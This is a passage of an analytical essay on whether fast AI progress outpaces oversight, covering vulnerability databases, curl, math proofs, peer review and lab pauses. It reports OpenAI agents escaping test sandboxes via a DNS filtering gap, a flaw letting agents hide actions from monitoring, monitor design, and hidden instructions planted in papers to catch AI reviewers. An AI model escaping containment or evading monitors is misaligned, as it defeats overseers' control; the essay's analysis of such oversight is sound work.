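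His sample cannot separate speed from capability either, because the most capable systems are also the ones that change fastest. A better comparison would measure the same model twice, after giving evaluators different amounts of time. METR has in effect done this with Claude Opus 4.5. With its original tasks, the upper end of its range was 4.4 times the central estimate. After it enlarged the task set in January 2026, the upper end was 2.3 times the central estimate. The model had not changed, so at that level of capability extra time improved the measurement. Three weeks later, METR had to measure Claude Opus 4.6, and the range was wide again.

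## What has happened to review systems flooded with AI output

Some institutions review items such as software flaws or mathematical proofs one at a time. Their problem, unlike that of AI evaluators, is that AI lets people submit far more items. The workload at several of these institutions multiplied within months during 2026.

### The US vulnerability database

People who find a security flaw in software can register it in an international programme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies each entry into its National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies rely on these details to find flawed software on their systems and decide what to fix first.

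The database's backlog began with a lapsed contract, not with AI. Analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when the contract that supplied them ended and work almost stopped, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST's managers had known since July 2022 that they would need a new contractor. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had paid about half of the database's costs, had also stopped contributing. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new analysts were not fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

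Better management could probably have stopped this growth. The Inspector General estimated that a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed about 5,300 entries a month. About 4,000 a month arrived in 2025, so such a team would have cut the backlog by about 1,300 a month. The analysts also had other duties and processed about 3,500 a month.

Google's count of newly disclosed flaws then more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Greig 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). By mid-November the year's total had reached 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Even the Inspector General's best hypothetical team could have handled only about half of the flaws disclosed in August.

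AI does not explain all of the growth. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 per cent a year. In the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, only slightly above that trend. The trend would have produced about 54,000 entries by mid-November, so a little under half of the actual total is above trend. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most new entries to searches with AI. He could be right even if the old trend would have continued without AI, because people may now use AI to find flaws they would once have found by hand. No single company is responsible for the surge. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's flaw-finding programme with only 442 entries.

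Some of the new entries are false. The software company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one source, yet the entries reached the US database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*).

On 15 April 2026, before most of the surge, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now prioritises entries such as flaws in critical software and flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It moved every unanalysed entry from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled", so those entries no longer counted as backlog although NIST had not analysed them. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, but answering emails was one of the tasks that had kept analysts from their main work.

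NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had already supplied one. This is probably a small loss, because when the Inspector General's specialists scored 69 flaws twice, with a different person each time, the two assessments matched for only eight. The lists of affected products are harder to replace, because CISA stopped making its own in December 2024 and no other government source exists.

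Slower growth would have given NIST more time to automate. At 29 per cent annual growth, new entries would not have reached 100,000 a year until late 2028. NIST asked the public for ideas on automating the database only in August 2026, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). But it might have wasted much of the extra time, like the brokers of the 1960s. It had failed to use 19 months' warning about its contract, and the Inspector General found that it had no strategic plan for the database. The persistence test cannot be applied until arrivals slow down.

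### Security reports to curl

Many software projects pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who report security flaws. One was curl, a free data-transfer program that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. During 2025 the team received more and more reports of flaws that AI had made up, and each report took time to disprove.

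Stenberg tried several remedies, which LWN describes. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project then ended its rewards, and the rest of 2026 went as follows:

| Month | Security reports | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Fewer at first, some still false | Ended rewards and moved reporting to another website |
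| March and April | Twice the 2025 rate, mostly of high quality | Returned to the old website, still without rewards |
| May and June | More than one a day | Worked longer hours and prepared a record 13 flaws for publication |
| July | None accepted | Took a month off from security reports |
| October | 22 confirmed flaws awaiting publication | Brought the next release forward because one flaw was serious |

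According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15 to 16 per cent of reports described a real vulnerability by April, at least as high a share as before the flood of false reports. Ending the rewards may have driven off people who were only after money, but maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better AI tools would explain why reports improved in so many projects at about the same time.

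The improvement created a harder problem, because a project can safely reject false reports, but a true report describes a flaw that attackers could find with the same tools. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that the flood of reports continued although he was working more than ever, and that his wife had told him she was concerned about his hours.

The July break resembles the New York Stock Exchange's 1968 decision to close one day a week. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers felt relief within days and caught up on work they had neglected. Other requests piled up during the break, but the team brought that queue back to normal after returning. Stenberg does not know whether attackers benefited, but he would be surprised if they had. A break like this may also prevent the resignations that can make overload permanent.

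The curl project still works, and fixes more flaws than before. The 22 flaws awaiting publication in October equal about a tenth of all the security fixes in curl's history up to the previous release. The number of maintainers limits how many reports the project can handle. If reports had increased fivefold over ten years, it would have had more time to recruit more maintainers, but volunteers and money might have been just as scarce.

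### Breach reports in Japan

Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The commission received 1,256 reports of unauthorised access in fiscal year 2025. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), it received fewer than 200 a month from April to June 2026. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, and *Double Trouble* gives 830 for the first 16 days of October. At that pace, the commission would receive about 1,600 in a full month, five times as many as in September.

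Attacks may have increased less than reports, because one attack on a cloud provider can require many of its customers to file reports. How much AI contributed is also uncertain. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

Neither account mentions delays at the commission, so the figures are evidence of a sudden load, not of a failure. The commission published preliminary statistics for the first time, and the government promised emergency countermeasures. Whether oversight keeps working will depend on how many breaches the commission can investigate, since a regulator can receive reports on time without acting on them.

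### Mathematics after the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

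Referees normally check a proof by following every step, so longer proofs take more work. With proof-checking software such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows from the rules. Anyone can rerun the test without trusting the author. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what the paper claims. For example, a theorem about numbers that are both positive and negative is automatically true because no such numbers exist, but it is worthless. The work of confirming the meaning depends mainly on the length of the theorem and its definitions, which may fill a page when the proof fills hundreds.

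About 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with such code, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). If each of the other 400 or so took a referee a week, they would need about 400 weeks of skilled work. The world's mathematicians could manage that once, but not every month. AI can also write the missing code, so the capacity to check correctness can grow with the number of proofs.

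No program can establish in the same way whether a theorem matters. Mathematicians judge a result by whether it explains something, connects separate fields or offers a method others can use, and they have to understand it first. If a result solves a well-known problem, that is some evidence that it matters, because people already cared about the answer. If AI systems begin to pose their own problems, the solutions will lack even that evidence.

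On 11 September, less than four weeks before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to this use of AI. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding. The release showed that the declaration did not bind OpenAI, but it is not evidence that an established norm had collapsed, because mathematicians had never had the power to tell AI companies which problems to work on.

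Norms about authorship are older and matter more for oversight. An author answers for mistakes, and readers use the author's reputation to decide which papers to read. Quanta Magazine reported in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic names its model Claude as the author.

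OpenAI's quick withdrawal suggests that a company can take responsibility for its mistakes. Refereeing may suffer more than accountability, because it depends on authors reviewing one another's work without pay. A company that posts hundreds of papers without supplying referees increases the work for existing referees.

Slower growth would help mathematicians agree on rules and develop ways to sort results, but it would not reduce the number of papers they eventually have to read each year. If they can carefully judge the importance of only a fixed number of papers a year, slower growth would only delay the point at which they can't keep up.

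### Peer review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where submissions were already growing fast before many authors could use AI to write whole papers. ICLR, one of the largest, received about 7,300 papers for its 2024 conference, 11,600 for 2025 and 19,500 for 2026. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written about 1 per cent of the 2026 papers in full but 21 per cent of the reviews. Such software makes mistakes, but the difference suggests that AI had affected how papers were reviewed more than how many were submitted.

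The organisers of ICML, another large conference, hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but did. The instructions would lead a language model to put particular phrases into its review. In March 2026 the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because each had an author who had broken the agreement as a reviewer.

These conferences do not build up a backlog, because they decide by a fixed date and can require authors to review. Overload would show up as careless reviews, which could continue even if submissions fell. But AI saves a reviewer time whether submissions grow quickly or slowly, so the availability of the tools explains AI-written reviews better than the speed of growth does. An AI-written review may also be better than a hurried human one, so the share of AI-written reviews does not measure how much review quality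 has declined.

### Closed schemes and lost practices

So far, these cases fall into four groups:

| Outcome by late 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Backlog cleared | Ordinary requests to curl after the July break |
| Function kept under new rules | Security reports to curl; checks of whether a proof is correct |
| Practice abandoned | Rewards at curl; analysis of every entry in the US database |
| Too early to tell | Breach reports in Japan; judging the importance of AI proofs; reviews at AI conferences |

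Abandoning a practice is evidence of tipping only if the institution also loses its function and cannot regain it. The curl project offered rewards to get useful reports. It now receives more of them without paying, and it could bring the rewards back at any time. Although the flood of AI reports forced curl to close the scheme, doing so was a sensible change of method.

The US vulnerability database is a more worrying case. Sorting entries by risk makes sense because attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of them, according to VulnCheck. But that share has stayed stable, so the number of exploited flaws grows in proportion to the total. Exploited flaws also need quick attention. Google saw attackers use one flaw, found by an AI agent, within four days of its publication. From February 2024 to December 2025, NIST failed to analyse 34 per cent of newly listed exploited flaws within one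 working day, the standard the Inspector General considered reasonable.

Users may also stop depending on the database. The Inspector General surveyed people who had signed a 2024 letter complaining about it, and 75 per cent of respondents said they relied on the database less. The signatories were already dissatisfied, and about 300,000 users still downloaded data in the month to 7 April 2026. But if security companies build their own substitutes, Congress may see less reason to fund the public version, and smaller organisations that cannot pay for the substitutes would lose out even after the flood subsides.

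NIST acknowledges that its new criteria may miss some dangerous flaws. Researchers could measure how often this happens by counting how many exploited flaws had been left in the lowest category. A low and stable count would support the new method, while a rising count would mean that the database was losing its function.

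## What happens when growth is slowed or oversight is sped up

NIST cannot control how many software flaws people report, but an AI company can stop training its own models. If speed defeats an oversight institution, the institution should do better when growth slows or when it adapts faster. In 2026 several organisations tried to slow growth or to adapt faster.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause came after OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also cites as a reason early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the top of its scale for cyber capabilities. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its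 largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Meanwhile, staff strengthened the barriers around training and removed shared services that agents might exploit. They also extended monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and described the safeguards for its release, so the slowdown did not delay the model for long.

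On 20 September another agent escaped. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety argument for this run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach it, and monitoring detected this.

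OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but it didn't announce the wider halt until 25 September, so much of the work may have stopped for only about a week. ChatGPT kept running throughout.

During the pause, OpenAI blocked the escape route in two independent layers. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any such frontier run. By November, OpenAI's most advanced training ran without live internet access, and a model had to pass one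 safety review before staff could use it and another before its release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI therefore used the time, but it is less clear that it needed a pause to do so, because there is no otherwise identical company that kept training to compare it with. Staff learned where to look from the escapes, and they might have made the same repairs while training continued. Outsiders have also confirmed only part of the improvement. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several further vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

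Pauses this short help only institutions that react quickly. In the lag model, an institution with a three-year response time closes just over 1 per cent of its lag in two weeks, while one with a two-week response time closes 63 per cent. Most regulators are more like the first, and OpenAI's security staff are more like the second. When growth resumes at the old speed, the lag returns to its old level unless the institution has learned to adapt faster. Any lasting benefit of OpenAI's pauses would come from the permanent monitoring and testing.

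They also did not slow AI much. At a doubling time of 129 days, AI's time horizon grows by about 8 per cent in two weeks. Pausing would bring the doubling time back to the historical 210 days only if all leading companies stopped for about 20 weeks a year and did not make up for it by working faster in between.

Rivals did not pause when OpenAI did. After its own models broke out of tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This probably slowed Anthropic too, but it was responding to its own incidents. Both companies launched new models on 22 September, two days after the second escape by an OpenAI model.

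### Waymo and the freeways

California slowed deployment instead of development. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Fortune reported that month in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans".

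The restriction shows that an overseer can still detect and correct a fault in a fast-growing service. Because it left most of the service running, it was also unlikely to cause the kind of return tipping that a sudden withdrawal can bring. But it provides little evidence about the effect of speed, because the cars would have mishandled freeway closures however slowly Waymo had expanded, although less often with fewer cars on the road.

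Limiting deployment can also lead to deaths. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, so people who drive themselves instead may be less safe. But that average does not show how the cars perform in freeway construction zones. It is too early to know if Waymo and California will use the time well. Carscoops reported that by 30 November the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

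### Promising not to go too fast

OpenAI slowed down after something had gone wrong. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposed a limit that would apply beforehand. Each company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models under its current procedures, and would commit not to go faster. Rapid progress can defeat those procedures because tests go out of date sooner, outside overseers have to decide more quickly, staff have less time to notice dangers that nobody is testing for, and whistleblowers may not have time to speak up. In the lag model, the limit would be αw, and a company with faster procedures could set a higher one.

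Forethought also proposed that a company pause if it made three years' worth of software progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, in 18 months or less, plausibly because of AI. The company could continue only with strong protections, such as an outside body's approval of major decisions and security that keeps out hostile states. A company that used to halve the computation needed for training every year would reach this trigger if it cut that computation to an eighth in 18 months. METR found that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the trigger may be close, but the two figures are not directly comparable because METR measured overall capabilities and used a later baseline.

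A company may exceed the speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Without this exception, a careful company that kept its promise could lose the lead to a careless one, which would then control the most powerful AI. But the exception also means that one careless company near the front can release all the others from their limits. Because each company has reason to see its rivals as careless, an outside body would have to judge quickly whether a competitor is "demonstrably" less cautious.

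Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November 2026. Developers would agree on a maximum capability and stay below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to a Chinese summary of his proposal, 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026). He warned that AI could start accelerating its own development as early as 2027.

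Such a cap also protects against failures that speed does not cause. If evaluators could never oversee models above some level, a speed limit would only delay the failure, while Pachocki's cap would prevent it because the evaluators would never reach the milestone. Companies also would not have to estimate a safe speed, but they would need a trustworthy measure of how well they can monitor AI, and they would have a commercial interest in doing well on it.

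Capability is difficult to measure too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits could rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But developers can make a model far more capable by training it on practical tasks or giving it more computation when it answers, and neither necessarily improves its perplexity. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

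No shared limit exists yet. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree on one. OpenAI acknowledges that its own pause hurt it competitively and that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Governments could make a limit binding, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

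### Using AI to speed up oversight

Faster oversight would avoid much of this conflict, because a company can adopt it without waiting for its rivals. The best evidence that AI can help comes from an experiment at Anthropic, described by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (August 2026). AI agents worked as researchers and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

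In this experiment, people had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. OpenAI's test of its own barriers had the same advantage, because an agent either gets out or does not. Agents can also monitor models by reading records of what they do. A company that runs twice as many agents can run twice as many monitors, if it is willing to pay for the computation.

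AI does much worse when nobody can score the answer quickly. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in "TASTE" (August 2026), which contains 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Even 60 per cent may overstate the model's ability, because someone who guessed would do as well about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

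The experts' preferences may be wrong, and 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably. Still, models improved greatly at other tasks between August and November but showed no sign of improving at this one. METR's staff similarly found no useful designs among the AI tests that models had proposed. If this pattern lasts, AI will help oversight more with dangers that people already understand than with deciding what to look for next.

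Relying on AI to monitor AI is also risky, because the written reasoning that monitors read does not always reflect a model's goals accurately, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

None of these studies compared an oversight institution that used AI with a similar one that did not. They show that AI can speed up particular tasks, but this doesn't necessarily make the whole institution faster.

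### The slowest step

OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, and argues that safeguards will then grow stronger along with the models. If AI speeds up oversight as much as it speeds up capability research, faster growth won't necessarily widen the gap between capability and oversight. The usual reply is that an institution can act only as fast as its slowest necessary step.

The escape of 20 September is a small example. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, so instant detection would have saved 15 minutes at most. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.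 That system would remove most of the delay if staff spent those hours finding and shutting down the right programs, but very little if they spent them deciding what to do.

For a regulator, the steps take months. Suppose that it needs three years to revise a rule and that AI speeds up the desk work twelvefold:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence and draft the rule | 12 months | 1 month |
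| Consult the public | 6 months | 5 months |
| Decide | 6 months | 6 months |
| Give companies time to comply | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 36 months | 24 months |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, making one step twelve times as fast makes the regulator only 1.5 times as fast. The fastest AI growth it can keep up with also becomes 1.5 times as fast. But the fall in the doubling time from 210 to 129 days has already made AI growth about 1.6 times as fast, so the regulator's lag would still be about 9 per cent longer than it was before either change.

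Consultation is hard to speed up because its purpose is to give people a chance to object. An AI system can summarise 10,000 comments in an hour, but people still need weeks to hear about a proposal, work out how it affects them and write a reply. Legislators could also have AI draft a law overnight, but they would still have to understand it, bargain over it and answer to voters for it. If they skip these steps, the law passes sooner, but opponents have better grounds to challenge or ignore it. Some evidence also takes years to appear, whatever tools researchers use.

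Capability research also has slow steps, because companies have to wait for new chips, raise money and build data centres. Forethought notes that these delays currently restrain competition between them. If AI keeps speeding up coding but not the supply of chips, chip supply could limit capability growth. Forethought mainly worries that better software alone might drive rapid progress, so that waiting for chips would no longer hold companies back. The objection that AI helps capability research and oversight equally is therefore strongest while hardware remains scarce. It also assumes that companies give oversight enough of their AI labour. Forethought suggests that once AI does much of the research, companies should use more than twice as much computation for solving alignment as for improving capabilities, again with an exception for a company that risks falling behind a less cautious rival.

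How long a step takes is often a political choice. EU lawmakers, for example, could have shortened the AI Act's transition periods. Lawmakers can also complete slow steps in advance. They could debate and vote now on what a regulator may do if a model crosses a particular danger threshold. The debate would take just as long, but the regulator could act within days of the model crossing the threshold. OpenAI did something similar when it decided in advance that staff must pause a run unless they can dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. For legislation, this approach works only for dangers that legislators can foresee and evaluators can measure.

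## What experts expect, and why they disagree

About four in five European experts surveyed in 2024 thought AI was likely to develop too fast for governments. The survey, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), was a policy Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. It is designed to bring out disagreement rather than the consensus an ordinary Delphi seeks. The researchers invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. The 22 who answered the first round included eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and only two people from industry.

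In the first round, panel members rated the statement that AI would develop "too fast for governments to keep up" over the next ten years and leave regulatory gaps. Eighteen of the 22 considered this likely or very likely, and the other four were neutral. Eighteen of the 21 who rated its desirability considered it undesirable or very undesirable. The second round did not repeat the statement, so panel members could not revise their answers. This makes the result closer to a small opinion poll from spring 2024 than to a considered group judgement.

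The statement describes the pacing problem, which need not end in collapse. One panel member came closer to the idea of tipping, warning that if governments wait until a technology is widely adopted, the market may settle into an "unsafe equilibrium" in which it is harder to intervene. Another rejected the premise that regulation always lags, arguing that laws can set out values that any new technology must respect. This panel member gave the AI Act as an example, although lawmakers had to add to it because of ChatGPT.

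The second round asked what would keep EU rules on AI from becoming obsolete. Of 18 respondents, 84 per cent rated money and staff for enforcement as important, 78 per cent rated regular amendments as important, and only half rated regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, as important. In the lag model, more staff and regular amendments would raise an institution's adaptation rate. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that lasting political commitment matters more than how lawmakers draft a rule. The panel expected governments to fall behind but also thought the outcome depended on resources and political will, which the same-level comparison has to hold fixed.

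### Governance failure as one of 24 risks

A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked how much harm would follow if oversight fell behind. It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the 24 risks it covered was "governance failure", defined as rules and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development" and therefore cannot manage its risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 155 claimed expertise in this one.

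For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their present practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

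Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was about 14 per cent for governance failure and 17 per cent for competition between AI developers. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for governance failure fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. This lower estimate is hard to interpret, because if governments are making sensible efforts against AI risks, governance has at least partly succeeded.

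Neither scenario specifies how fast AI improves, so the ratings combine the effects of speed, capability and politics. Experts' comments mention all three. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of causing catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another held AI companies more responsible if they lobby against regulation, which they could do at any speed of progress. A third, writing about dangerous capabilities, thought that AI was already developing faster than oversight and that nobody could contain such capabilities once they had spread.

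The percentages are also probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also did not ask whether oversight would recover. A loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if regulators then became stricter and more effective, as Wall Street's overseers did after 1970.

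### The speed that researchers prefer

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Only 5 per cent chose much slower progress.

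These answers reflect benefits such as new medicines as well as many kinds of risk, so a researcher could expect regulators to fail and still prefer faster progress. "Current speed" meant the speed in 2023. Progress has since accelerated, so a researcher who still preferred the 2023 speed would now have to answer "slower". If the question was asked again in 2025 or 2026, the results don't seem to be available.

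None of these surveys included a question about a critical rate, but a future survey could. Researchers could pick an institution, such as the FDA, and describe a level of AI capability. They could then ask experts how likely the institution would be to still work if AI reached that level in two, five or fifteen years, with the same yearly budget and powers in each case. They could also ask whether the institution would recover within five years after growth slowed. The answers would still be guesses, but they would separate the expected effect of how fast AI improves from that of how capable it becomes.

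### Role-playing games about fast AI progress

Policy exercises can show how people behave under time pressure. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies as AI becomes more capable. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues published lessons from 43 games held over four years. The facilitators reported that races between teams made the situation less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

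These are facilitators' impressions, not measurements. The players also know they are in a game, and its designers influence how fast AI improves in the game. Designers could run the same game at two speeds, with the same AI systems arriving after two rounds in one version and after six in the other. This would be a cheap way to compare human decisions at the same level of AI capability, although a game that lasts an afternoon cannot include the years in which a regulator hires or loses staff. The published lessons do not include such a comparison.

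### Slow institutions as a danger

Two influential essays from spring 2025 disagree about whether institutions will have time to adapt. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on the growth of research effort. They estimate that the efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold a year, while the computing hardware available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Together, these let companies run 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. While AI does only a small share of research, its growth has little effect on total research effort. But if AI's contribution equalled that of all human researchers and kept growing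 25-fold a year, the total would grow 13-fold in the next year. They expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

To illustrate what this would mean for decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would take three months to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. If people did not think faster too, it would be as if technology advanced at its historical pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

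This thought experiment is a same-level comparison, because the same events happen at two speeds. Its only direct evidence is Kennedy's recollection, and he had reason to defend a process he had taken part in. It is also more about bad decisions than broken institutions. A government could make a terrible decision under time pressure and decide well again once it had more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse still worry about such mistakes because some decisions, such as who controls the most powerful AI, would be hard to reverse. A single mistake could then have permanent consequences even if the institution recovered.

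### Slow institutions as a protection

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to social change into four stages, each with its own speed limits. In slides for a World Bank talk of the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adoption begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organisations change how they work, and laws change too. A better model speeds up the first stage but does not by itself retrain staff or settle who is liable for mistakes.

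The limits are strictest where errors are dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the FDA enforce that caution.

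In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their view that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so the speed of capability growth matters less than most people think. They also distinguish access from use. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

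One of their examples weakens the conclusion that institutions will have time. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, which supports their claim that organisations adopt technology slowly. But an overseer that modernises this slowly might also waste whatever time slow adoption gives it.

### Where the two positions part

Both sides agree that people and organisations change slowly. They disagree about whether AI's effects depend on that change. If hospitals must retrain staff before AI can change patient care, the retraining delays AI's effects and gives the regulator time. But if AI can do research in a data centre with little human help, slow human change mainly holds back the regulator.

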